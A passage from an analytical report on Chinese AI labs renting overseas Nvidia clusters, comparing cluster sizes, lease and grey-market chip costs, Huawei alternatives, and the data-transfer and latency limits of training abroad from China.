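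How a provider divides the chips between sites can matter more than utilisation. If Oracle had spread Tencent's 100,000 chips evenly over four data centres, each site would have held 25,000 and could have finished the 10^26 run in 51 days, so Tencent would still have passed the test comfortably. It would also have passed with 100,000 H100s at a single site, which would need about 29 days. The Japanese deal has a smaller margin. If its chips were split equally between two sites, each site would have 7,500 and need 171 days, or nearly six months.

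The calculation also leaves out experiments and reinforcement learning. A company with a single rented cluster has to fit this work into the same period or do some of it on chips in China.

### Whether INF Tech's cluster was orders of magnitude too small

Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 14,300 B200s, 6.2 times as many as INF Tech's cluster has. That shortfall is large but less than one order of magnitude, so Tan's remark that INF Tech had orders of magnitude too few chips to train a new frontier model is too strong for a run of this size. The cluster would be a hundred times too small for a 90-day run of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is sixteen times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

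DeepSeek-V3 is an even clearer counterexample, if it counts as a frontier model of its time. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, though Nvidia slowed the links between chips. INF Tech's cluster has about two and a half times the peak speed of DeepSeek's.

The remark does hold for everything a leading lab does with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than 300 times as much computing power as INF Tech's cluster at the end of 2025, but OpenAI used its chips for research and for serving hundreds of millions of users as well as for final training runs. A small lab with a good training recipe and 2,300 Blackwells could train a respectable model, but it could not test many recipes at once and would lose weeks on each failed attempt.

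### Who can rent a large cluster

Tencent's contract with Oracle gives an idea of the payment terms the owner of a large cluster expects. According to Patrizio, Tencent was to pay about 30% of the contract upfront, or $2.1 billion, and the rest over five years. The upfront payment alone is fourteen times the value of Moonshot's Indonesian lease.

Owners ask for long commitments because they buy the chips with borrowed money, and a lender has little reason to finance 15,000 chips for a customer who wants them for three months. Nscale took out a loan for the Glomfjord chips, and the loan agreement includes Spring's contract, which suggests that the lender cared who would pay the rent. Oracle is also borrowing to expand, and Stan writes that it recently priced a $20 billion funding round with interest of up to 8.65%.

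A big internet company can accept a five-year term because it has other uses for the chips once a training run ends. Tencent's executives have said that new computing capacity would go first to training larger models and then to inference, with any surplus offered to Tencent Cloud customers. Moonshot also has plenty of users. Huxiu reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after releasing its K3 model, because it was running out of computing power. But it seems to lack the money or credit for a contract on Tencent's scale.

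Moonshot has looked for chips in several places. In November 2026 it was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It wanted them mainly for inference but also asked about capacity for training. If they were B200s, 8,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 161 days. They would also equal about 15% of Europe's AI computing capacity at the beginning of the year, as estimated by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, so few European providers could have offered that many from existing stock. US law did not yet restrict such rentals, as Hess (2026) notes in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, but it did two weeks later.

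A few days after the news about Europe, Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300s inside China, where US rules forbid their sale. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, which would need nearly 14 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of this size can run experiments or serve users. If the documents are genuine, Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, was willing to take a legal risk for very little computing power.

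### Competition from American customers

Chinese tenants have become a small part of the business of the companies they rent from. ByteDance provided nearly three-quarters of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. By autumn 2026, Nscale had signed contracts worth about $103 billion, including a deal with Anthropic worth up to $45 billion, according to 智东西's *被黄仁勋看中，曾辍学挖矿的他，拿下3000亿AI算力大单，把公司估值做到2300亿* (2026). The Chinese leases are worth about $3 billion, equal to roughly 3% of that total.

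The allocation of chips looks similar. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* puts Nscale's contracted supply at 200,000 GB300s, and Microsoft has agreed to take capacity at many of the planned sites. The 6,000 chips for Tencent are 3% of that supply. In Narvik, also in northern Norway, Nscale will install more than 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips for Microsoft in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Microsoft's order for this one site has thirteen times as many chips as ByteDance's cluster at Glomfjord, and each chip is faster.

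Chinese developers have also tried to get Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes negotiations over data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Chinese customers are likely to face limited allocations and, in some cases, queues, according to the article. It also cites a UBS estimate that China's largest cloud companies invested about $57 billion in a year, around a tenth of what their American counterparts spent. Data-centre owners therefore have reason to prefer American customers, who can usually sign for more chips and carry no risk that Washington will object.

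Nvidia's own policy also makes large clusters harder for Chinese companies to rent. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity. According to Huxiu, Nvidia's sales staff passed this on orally and applied it to new contracts. A neocloud with 10,000 B200s could then rent at most 4,900 to Chinese companies, and a cluster of 4,900 would need about 260 days for 10^26 FLOP. To rent 15,000 chips to one Chinese tenant, the neocloud would have to own more than 30,000 and find non-Chinese customers for the rest. Huxiu describes data-centre owners in Southeast Asia wondering where they would find enough of these customers.

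### How long a new cluster takes to build

A tenant that cannot find a free cluster has to wait for someone to build one. Huxiu reports that Chinese-backed operators in Johor can go from buying land to handing over a finished data hall in nine to twelve months. Computer Weekly reports that a conventional building takes 24 to 36 months, but that prefabricated modules can arrive within months. The owner also has to obtain the chips, connect them and test the network.

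Recent announcements suggest waits of several months to two years before rented clusters start operating. In July 2026, the press reported that Moonshot was leasing capacity in Indonesia, starting in 2027 at the earliest. The Australian company Firmus plans a 360 MW campus with 170,000 Nvidia chips on the Indonesian island of Batam, according to the June 2026 article *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026). The campus is due to start operating in 2027 and 2028, according to *Firmus при поддержке NVIDIA развернёт в Индонезии ИИ-кластер из 170 тыс. ускорителей* (ServerNews, 2026). Firmus is counting on customers to commit for years in advance.

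A lab that depends on new construction therefore has to decide, a year or more before training starts, how much computing its next model will need. If it orders too little, it cannot easily add chips at the same site, because another tenant may already have leased the neighbouring hall. A company that buys its own chips also has to wait for buildings and deliveries, but it can decide which project gets the next hall.

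### Malaysia's growth and the largest American sites

Most of the recent building for Chinese tenants has been in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. In 2021, Johor's data centres had about 10 MW of computing equipment in operation. Huxiu reports that they had more than 900 MW by the end of 2025. The *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Chinese government research institute CAICT, gives Johor about 750 MW in 2025, based on a share of over 70% of Malaysia's 1,063 MW. CAICT projected the Malaysian total from 2024 statistics and past growth rates, so it may have missed some of the recent growth.

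Firmus's plan works out at about 2.1 kW per chip, presumably including cooling and networking. At that rate, the 250,000 B300s forecast for Johor would need about 530 MW, nearly 60% of the capacity that Huxiu reports for the whole state at the end of 2025. ByteDance is the biggest customer of Johor's Chinese-backed operators, but the state's data centres also serve other companies and hold many ordinary servers. The forecast is believable if construction continued quickly in 2026. Even then, that many chips would probably occupy many buildings, and ByteDance could use them all for a single training run only if fast links connected the buildings.

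The uncertainty matters less for the scale test than for the national total. With half as many chips, the Johor cluster would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. With a tenth as many, it would take 51 days and would still be the largest rented cluster in the table.

For comparison, Oracle has been building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, to hold more than 300,000 B300-equivalents. If the forecast for Johor is right, ByteDance rents a cluster up to five-sixths the size of Abilene, one of the largest American training sites. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be at most a twentieth of Abilene, and INF Tech's cluster less than a hundredth. American labs can also draw on several large sites. OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about three times the forecast for Johor.

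Another Chinese company that wanted a cluster the size of Abilene would need about 640 MW, or 60% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity in 2025 by CAICT's count. CAICT expects capacity in the six main Southeast Asian markets to grow from 4.4 GW in 2025 to over 10 GW in 2030, so the region could eventually hold several clusters of that size. Firmus's 360 MW Batam campus would be just over half that size, and most of its chips will probably not be running before 2028.

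## What rental costs compared with smuggled, licensed and Chinese chips

In November 2026, renting the best American chips was cheaper for Chinese companies than buying them on the grey market, though it was probably not the cheapest way to get computing power. A B300 rented for about $7 an hour, or a little over $3 per H100e. A company that bought one at that month's highest grey-market price and used it for five years would pay nearly twice as much per hour. Licensed H200s and Huawei's chips probably cost about half as much as rental for the same peak speed, but few H200s have reached mainland China, and Huawei's chips usually achieve less of their peak speed in training.

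### Market rents in 2026

Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that says it tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, publishes an index of B300 rental prices. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), the index stood at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, compared with $4.55 a year earlier. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, says neoclouds in Asia now have spare capacity because of the new US restrictions and are offering it to American buyers. This spare capacity can explain only part of the decline, because the price had already begun to fall in October.

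Older chips are cheaper by the hour but not always per unit of computing. One American provider listed the H100 at $2.73 an hour and the H200 NVL, a slower version of the H200, at $3.62 (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026). Advertised prices can overstate what customers pay by nearly 30%. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for H100s, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

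Customers who signed early paid much less. The head of the AI company Baseten said in June that its provider would raise the price of a B200 from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour when the contract came up for renewal in October, according to 钛媒体's *算力租赁概念拉升，东方国信20cm涨停*. The price of a one-year H100 lease had by then risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and providers had no chips left to rent on demand (中财网, *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续*, 2026).

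The table converts these rents to H100e.

| Chip and kind of price | Date (2026) | Per chip-hour | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year lease | June | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| H100, transactions | Mid-October | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| H100, median advertised price | Mid-October | $3.53 | $3.53 |
| H200 NVL, one provider's list price | 8 October | $3.62 | $4.29 |
| B200, Baseten's renewal | October | $5.10 | $2.24 |
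| B300, Liquid Compute index | 24 November | $7.19 | $3.15 |

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives much higher "implied" rents for 28 November, at $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The B300 figure is about 50% above Liquid Compute's from four days earlier. Implied prices presumably come from a calculation rather than signed contracts, so they are better treated as upper bounds. At $10.85 an hour, a rented B300 would cost $4.76 per H100e-hour.

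Prices on longer contracts follow the market more slowly. From May to November, B200 rents rose by 28% on the spot market, 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year leases of Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, were paying twice the original price (DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026)).

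An average rent probably understates the cost of a cluster for frontier training. SemiAnalysis found that average contract prices for renting B300s and GB300s fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips without very fast networks, but still rising sharply for large, tightly linked ones, as reported in 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). Musk's company SpaceX rents out part of its supercomputer, which gives him a reason to talk prices up. But the distinction makes sense, because several small clusters cannot replace a large one in pretraining.

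### What Chinese tenants seem to have paid

The cancelled Oracle lease would have cost Tencent $7 billion for about 100,000 chips over five years, or roughly $1.60 per chip-hour. If the chips were about as fast as H100s, that is also the price per H100e-hour, well below the October market rate. If they were B200s, the price would be only $0.70 per H100e-hour, which seems too low. Tencent would have paid $70,000 per chip in total, hardly enough to cover buying a new Blackwell, five years of interest and the electricity, so the chips were more likely an older model.

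Tencent's deal in Japan comes to $80,000 per B200, or $4.57 an hour if the lease lasts two years, $3.04 if it lasts three and $1.83 if it lasts five. When Tencent signed at the end of 2025, B300s rented for around $4.55 an hour, and Baseten's old contract cost $2.63 an hour for a B200. A lease of two to three and a half years would therefore best match those prices.

The cluster ByteDance rents from Nscale in Norway provides a third estimate. Huxiu dates the start of the lease to May 2025, and ByteDance provided nearly three-quarters of Nscale's $33 million revenue that year. If ByteDance's whole share paid for 2,304 B200s running from the beginning of May, the rent was about $1.80 per chip-hour. The real rate was probably higher, because new clusters seldom start all at once. Nscale borrowed about $45,600 per chip, and would need more than $2 per chip-hour to recover that, plus interest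 and running costs, over five years.

These averages leave out several costs. Tencent was to pay $2.1 billion of the Oracle contract in advance. At 10% interest, this would cost about $525 million more than equal payments over five years, adding 12 cents to the hourly price. If the chips sat idle for 20% of the contracted hours, each hour of use would cost $2.00 instead of $1.60. Some leases include electricity, storage and fast networking, while others charge extra for them, so two contracts with the same headline value can differ in price by 10% or more.

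### What the chips cost to buy in China

The grey-market price of a server with eight B300s rose about fivefold in 2026. 雷峰网's *B300半年涨三倍；大厂集体绕开算力中转站* reports that sellers in China asked a little over 4 million yuan (about $600,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar) after the Chinese New Year and more than 12 million yuan ($1.7 million) by early August. The price had reached $2.8 million by 9 November (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). By 26 November it was as high as $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

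Ferreira's comparison implies that a B300 server costs about $600,000 in the United States. The smuggling premium used to be much smaller. Epoch AI found that resale prices in 2024 and 2025 were about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, a broker sold chips worth about $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%.

Fear of new restrictions probably caused some of the increase in November. Traders began stockpiling restricted chips that month because they expected a US crackdown on smuggling, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Outside China, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese tenants (Stan, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, 2026). The premium widened because the same chip became scarcer inside China and easier to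 find elsewhere.

A grey-market buyer can also lose money without getting a server. 雷峰网 describes at least three or four deals in which the supposed seller had no stock and wanted the buyer's financial and purchasing data. 钛媒体's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了* recounts an apparently ordinary order that also failed. In June 2026 the aerospace parts maker Maixinlin agreed to buy 128 computing servers for 890 million yuan, about $1 million each, and paid a deposit of 267 million yuan. It had received none by December, when it cancelled the contract and asked for its deposit back.

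Licensed H200s are far cheaper. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip, with the US government taking 25%. The buyer pays $27,000 if Nvidia absorbs that share, or about $34,000 if Nvidia adds it to the price. The rest of the server might cost another $8,000 per chip, so the full price per chip is probably between $35,000 and $42,000.

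The US licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200 chips, but most of each allowance has to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so money is not what has kept these chips out of Chinese data centres.

Huawei does not publish prices for its Ascend chips. Press reports in 2025 put the price of its CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, at about $8 million, or $21,000 per chip, including the links between them. A 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak speed. The newer Ascend 950 may be better value. Huxiu reports that when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said it would lower its prices once Huawei was shipping large 950 systems in quantity. But DeepSeek was talking about the cost of serving users, and a chip that is cheap for inference may be less attractive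 for training.

### From purchase price to hourly cost

To compare a purchase with a rental, one spreads the price and the interest over the hours in which the owner will have the chip, then adds what it costs to run:

hourly cost = price × (1 + interest rate × years ÷ 2) ÷ (8,760 × years) + running costs

The formula halves the interest because an owner who repays a loan steadily owes about half the price on average. There are 8,760 hours in a year. Running costs include power, data centre space and repairs.

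The examples below assume five years of use, 10% interest and no resale value. They also assume running costs of $0.80 an hour for a B300 and $0.50 for an H200 or a 910C. These are rough figures, and electricity prices vary widely by location. But doubling the running costs of a smuggled B300 would raise its August cost by only about 12%, because the purchase price is so high.

At the August price of 12 million yuan per server, a smuggled B300 cost about $214,000. Interest raises that to $268,000, or $6.12 for each of the 43,800 hours in five years. Running costs bring the total to $6.92 per hour. A B300 is about 2.28 H100e, so the cost per H100e-hour is $3.03. At the highest November price, $425,000 per chip, the cost per H100e-hour is $5.67.

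For a licensed H200 at $35,000, the purchase and interest come to $1.00 an hour and the total to $1.50. Adding the 25% share to the chip's price would raise the total to $1.69. A 910C costs about $1.09 an hour, but its peak speed is lower than an H100's, so it costs $1.44 per H100e-hour.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-equivalent hours at 40% utilisation and about 9.4 million at 30%, a plausible rate for Huawei's chips.

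| Route | Purchase price per chip | Cost per H100e-hour | Cost of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 rented at the November index price | – | $3.15 | $22 million |
| H100 rented at the October transaction price | – | $2.74 | $19 million |
| Tencent's Oracle lease, if the chips matched the H100 | – | $1.60 | $11 million |
| Smuggled B300, August | $214,000 | $3.03 | $21 million |
| Smuggled B300, late November | $425,000 | $5.67 | $40 million |
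| Licensed H200, 25% share included in the price | $35,000 | $1.50 | $11 million |
| Licensed H200, 25% share added to the price | $42,000 | $1.69 | $12 million |
| Huawei 910C at 40% utilisation | $21,000 | $1.44 | $10 million |
| Huawei 910C at 30% utilisation | $21,000 | $1.44 | $13 million |

The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because its price includes the network within each system, while the prices of Nvidia servers leave out the network between them. Including that network would add perhaps 10 to 15 cents to the H200's hourly cost. But the calculation also leaves out the work of adapting software to Huawei's chips, and it assumes that all the chips keep running, although Nvidia won't repair smuggled servers.

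A large developer could afford any of these routes. The most expensive costs $40 million for 10^25 FLOP, and Moonshot was ready to spend nearly four times that on its Indonesian lease. Rents have also risen less than grey-market prices since DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek valued that run at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per H800-hour. At the October 2026 rental price for H100s, the same number of hours would cost about $7.6 million.

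The price of a single run is misleading, though, because a lab has to buy smuggled servers outright and can't pay for only the 7 million hours it needs. A lab that wants 15,000 Blackwells, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about three months, needs 1,875 servers. These would have cost $3.2 billion on the grey market in August and $6.4 billion at the highest November price, if sellers had that many. Renting 15,000 B300s for a year at the index price costs about $945 million. Rental is therefore more affordable for a company short of cash, even where owning would be cheaper in the long run.

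### When buying is cheaper than renting

If a company could buy B300 servers at the US price, owning them would become cheaper than renting in less than a year and a half. The smuggling premium makes that period considerably longer. The table shows how long the owner must keep the chips busy to break even with renting, at the index price of November 2026 and at that of a year earlier.

| Price of a B300 server | Multiple of the US price | Years to beat a rent of $7.19 | Years to beat a rent of $4.55 |
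|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| $1.2 million | 2 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| $1.7 million (August) | 2.9 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| $2.8 million (9 November) | 4.7 | 9.1 | More than 20 |
| $3.4 million (26 November) | 5.7 | 12.2 | More than 20 |

If a chip has a useful life of five years, a smuggled one is worth buying at up to about three times the US price at November 2026 rents, but only 1.75 times at late 2025 rents. Epoch AI puts the smuggled price at 1.5 to 2 times the US price, so in 2025 smuggling and renting probably cost a Chinese company about the same, and it could choose between them on other grounds, such as legal risk or the wish to keep data at home. By November 2026, smuggled chips were clearly more expensive than renting, unless a buyer expected rents to keep rising or could no longer rent.

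Idle time matters most when comparing ownership with hourly rental, because a renter stops paying when a job ends. A B300 bought at the US price would have to be in use for at least 41% of the hours in five years to cost less than renting by the hour. At the August grey-market price, the minimum was 96%. This favours hourly rental for experiments, which run intermittently. The comparison matters much less for a final training run, because a tenant usually has to lease the cluster for years.

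Licensed H200s cost less than rented H100s if they are busy at least 55% to 62% of the time or so, depending on who pays the 25% share. A large company that trains models and serves users on the same chips should easily keep them that busy.

Whether Huawei's chips are cheaper than rented Nvidia chips depends mostly on utilisation, the share of peak speed a chip reaches. If Nvidia's chips reach 40%, a 910C is cheaper than a B300 at November's rent above about 18%, and cheaper than an H100 at October's rent above 21%. To match the low price in Tencent's Oracle lease, it has to reach 36%. If the 910C now costs twice as much as in 2025, the thresholds for the two market rents rise to 28% and 32%. At 30% utilisation, it would then cost about the same as Nvidia chips rented at those market rates.

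Chinese chips have a low price per operation, but a six-month delay caused by software problems can easily cost a company more than the $9 million it saves on a run of 10^25 FLOP. The grey-market price suggests how much some Chinese companies will pay to avoid such problems. 雷峰网 mentions a large company in eastern China that was trying to buy perhaps more than 10,000 B300 servers. At the August price, the order would have cost at least 120 billion yuan, or $17 billion.

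### What the owner keeps

A tenant has no chips left when the lease ends, whereas an owner can keep using the hardware or sell it. This is a stronger argument for buying in China than elsewhere, because export controls have repeatedly pushed up the price of chips already in the country. Huxiu reports that the price of an A100 rose from about 40,000 yuan to nearly 250,000 in 2023. In June 2026, the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, Epoch AI notes, so owners can usually find a buyer.

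Someone who bought a B300 server in August for $1.7 million could have asked twice as much in late November. But a company that buys at $3.4 million is betting that the shortage will last. To do as well as a company renting at $7.19 an hour, it would have to resell the server after five years for about $2 million, more than three times the present US price. Looser controls, better Chinese chips or the release of the H200s in Hong Kong could each make that resale price impossible.

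Falling prices have already hurt some Chinese companies that buy hardware to rent it out. While Maixinlin was waiting for its servers, rents on multi-year contracts for Nvidia chips dropped by nearly 40%, according to 钛媒体. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% decline that SemiAnalysis measured in November, or with Nvidia's statement that renewal prices had doubled. The figure may reflect conditions in China, where rents have not always followed American ones. Earlier in the controls, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States (GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*).

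Owners also keep the profit that a tenant pays to the rental company. Litong Electronics, a Chinese firm with a steady supply of Nvidia chips and three-year contracts with large customers, earned a gross margin of 38.55% on renting out computing power in 2025, 钛媒体 reports. A large company that could buy chips at the same prices and keep them equally busy would save much of that margin. But Chinese companies cannot buy B300s at prices like Litong's, and the smuggling premium is now much larger than the rental company's margin.

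A long lease can also be valuable if rents rise after the tenant signs. If Oracle had supplied 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 at $1.60 per chip per hour, Tencent would have paid about $1 billion a year less than at October's market price. Tencent lost that saving when Oracle cancelled.

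## Moving data to a foreign cluster and running it from China

A Chinese lab can run a rented cluster in Malaysia or Norway from its own offices. Over a fast line, it can send the cluster all the training text for a large language model in less than a day, although a large collection of raw video can take months. Distance is a serious problem when chips in China and chips abroad have to work on the same training run. A tenant also has less control over the hardware than an owner and has to trust the company that runs it.

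### The hard drives of March 2025

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese company, was renting about 300 servers there. Huang and Lin (2025) report in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that the company's engineers had spent more than eight weeks improving the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. The four loaded the data onto the servers and later brought home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

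Accounts differ on how much data they took out. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* says each drive held 80 terabytes (TB), for a total of 4,800 TB. But it cites the Wall Street Journal, where Huang and Lin wrote that "the drives contained 80 terabytes" of spreadsheets, images and video clips. That most naturally means 80 TB in total, or about 1.3 TB per drive, an ordinary size. The largest hard disks on sale at the time held less than 40 TB. Huxiu also gives 80 TB as the total.

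The company had used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. In 2024 the engineers had carried all the drives in one bag, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs.

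After the story appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It added that Malaysian law did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The procedure was awkward, but the company returned to the same data centre within a year, so it presumably found the first visit worthwhile.

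### Which data is slow to move

The engineers chose to fly because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. File sizes count bytes and network speeds count bits, of which there are eight in a byte, so the time is:

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

Transferring 80 TB takes about seven days at 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) and 18 hours at 10 Gbps. A transfer time of more than two months implies a speed of around 0.1 Gbps, so the company's connection was probably no better than an ordinary international one. If copying and travelling took two days, carrying the data in suitcases was equivalent to an average speed of 3.7 Gbps.

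The table gives the times for other kinds of data. The video sizes are rough estimates that assume eight-second clips and footage compressed to 5 megabits per second, so an hour of video takes up 2.25 gigabytes and a clip 5 megabytes.

| Data | Size | At 1 Gbps | At 10 Gbps | At 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters, four bits each | 1.5 TB | 3 hours | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
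| 2.8 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 75 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Text, 15 trillion tokens | 44 TB | 4 days | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Hard drives of March 2025 | 80 TB | 7 days | 18 hours | 2 hours |
| 36 million video clips | 180 TB | 17 days | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 200 million video clips | 1 PB | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
| Hard drives, if each had held 80 TB | 4.8 PB | 444 days | 44 days | 4 days |
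| 20 million hours of raw video | 45 PB | 11 years | 417 days | 42 days |

Real transfers are slower, because other customers share the lines and some data gets lost on the way and has to be sent again.

The text row uses the size of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages described in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained its K2 model on a similar amount, 15.5 trillion tokens. Storing 15 trillion tokens takes about 30 to 60 TB, depending on the format. Training can also begin before all the text has arrived. A 90-day run that reads 44 TB once needs an average of only 0.045 Gbps, which even a slow office line can supply. Much of the text need not come from China, since FineWeb is drawn from Common Crawl, a public web archive that anyone can download directly to a server in Johor.

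For video, the answer depends on whether the lab sends raw footage or selected clips. *Aquarius* (2025), a technical report on models for marketing videos, rates video as several orders of magnitude more demanding than text or images in storage and processing. This is consistent with the table, where raw footage takes up a thousand times as much space as text. The table's figure of 20 million hours is the amount Nvidia's Cosmos model used, according to the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026). The same survey says smaller commercial models use 10 to 35 million selected clips, and *Goku* (2025) reports 36 million clips and 160 million images for the video model of that name. The selected clips take up only about four times as much space as the text. Nvidia's later Cosmos-Predict2.5 falls in between, with 200 million clips for pretraining, according to *World Simulation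 with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025).

A lab can therefore avoid most of the transfer by filtering its video in China. ByteDance's system for the model in *Seaweed-7B* (2025) can process over 500,000 hours of video a day, or about 1.1 PB at the assumed quality. Sending that much abroad every day would fill a 100 Gbps line, so it makes sense to filter the footage where the company already stores it. But filtering takes a lot of computing power, so a lab that does it in China still needs chips there.

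Data transfer is a real obstacle only for training on raw video at the largest scale, or for a company without a fast connection. A fast connection also makes mistakes much easier to correct. A team that finds a fault in 1 TB of its data can send a new version in a little over two hours at 1 Gbps, whereas the engineers who carried data in suitcases had to get nearly everything right before they left.

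The finished model is small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's largest model, which would take up 5.6 TB at two bytes each. Moonshot released it in a four-bit format, so the files are closer to 1.5 TB. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which an interrupted run can resume, is larger because it also records the state of the training program. At 14 bytes per parameter, a common figure, a checkpoint of a model this size would be about 39 TB and take nine hours to send to China at 10 Gbps. A lab could do that every few days and would then have a recent copy if it lost access to the cluster.

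Chinese law limits which data a lab can send abroad. In the comments on ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese computing power, a reader called the rules on exporting user data a bigger barrier to training abroad than network delays, and the author agreed that they were a big barrier. Public web text is safer to send to a foreign cluster than customers' conversations, which a lab may have to keep for later training on chips in China.

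### Whether latency rules out remote training

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, regardless of how much data the line can carry. ChinaTalk says latency probably rules out large-scale training on rented foreign chips, but gives no calculation. If this were right, the million H100e that it counts as rented would be of little use for pretraining. The reader who raised the export rules disputed the latency claim, but the author maintained that latency was a real issue.

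The delay that matters in training is the one between chips, rather than the one between the cluster and its operator in China. Beijing is about 4,350 km from Kuala Lumpur, and light in glass fibre travels roughly 200,000 km a second, so a message and its answer need at least 44 milliseconds, and perhaps 80 to 100 on a real route. Inside a cluster, according to Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*, chips exchange data in less than 10 microseconds, about ten thousand times faster than the round trip on a real route.

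Chips that share the work within each layer of a model typically exchange results four times per layer, twice while making a prediction and twice while working out the corrections. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, which makes 372 exchanges. The delays would total about 2 milliseconds at 5 microseconds per exchange, but about 30 seconds at 80 milliseconds per exchange, which would slow training drastically.

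If all the chips are in Malaysia, the messages they exchange during training don't have to travel to China. An engineer in Beijing starts the run with a command. The training program then reads its data from storage beside the chips and continues for days without further input. It sends back a few measurements per step, such as the current error, which reach the engineer a tenth of a second late. OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco also work remotely, using chips in Texas.

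Huxiu describes running foreign clusters from China as routine. It reports that remote login soon replaced the suitcases, and that teams in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai started training runs in Southeast Asia and northern Europe from their desks. They pretrained models abroad, then brought the parameters back to serve users on chips in China. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, described the same arrangement to Asia Times, in which a company exports its data, trains a model and imports the model back. He also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centres in Johor, so he has an interest in the arrangement but is well placed to know what tenants do.

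Latency does make some tasks more tiresome. Typing is unpleasant when the machine responds a tenth of a second late, and looking through large files remotely is slow. Tom's Hardware lists cross-border latency among the difficulties of renting Nvidia's Rubin chips, but says Chinese developers may manage without much trouble if they can rent enough systems.

### One training run on chips in two countries

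ChinaTalk's claim is much stronger for a lab that wants to combine its chips in China with rented ones, or to join two rented sites. The simplest way to do this is to put a full copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different text, and combine the corrections after every step. The sites then exchange fewer messages than chips that share a layer, but each message is very large.

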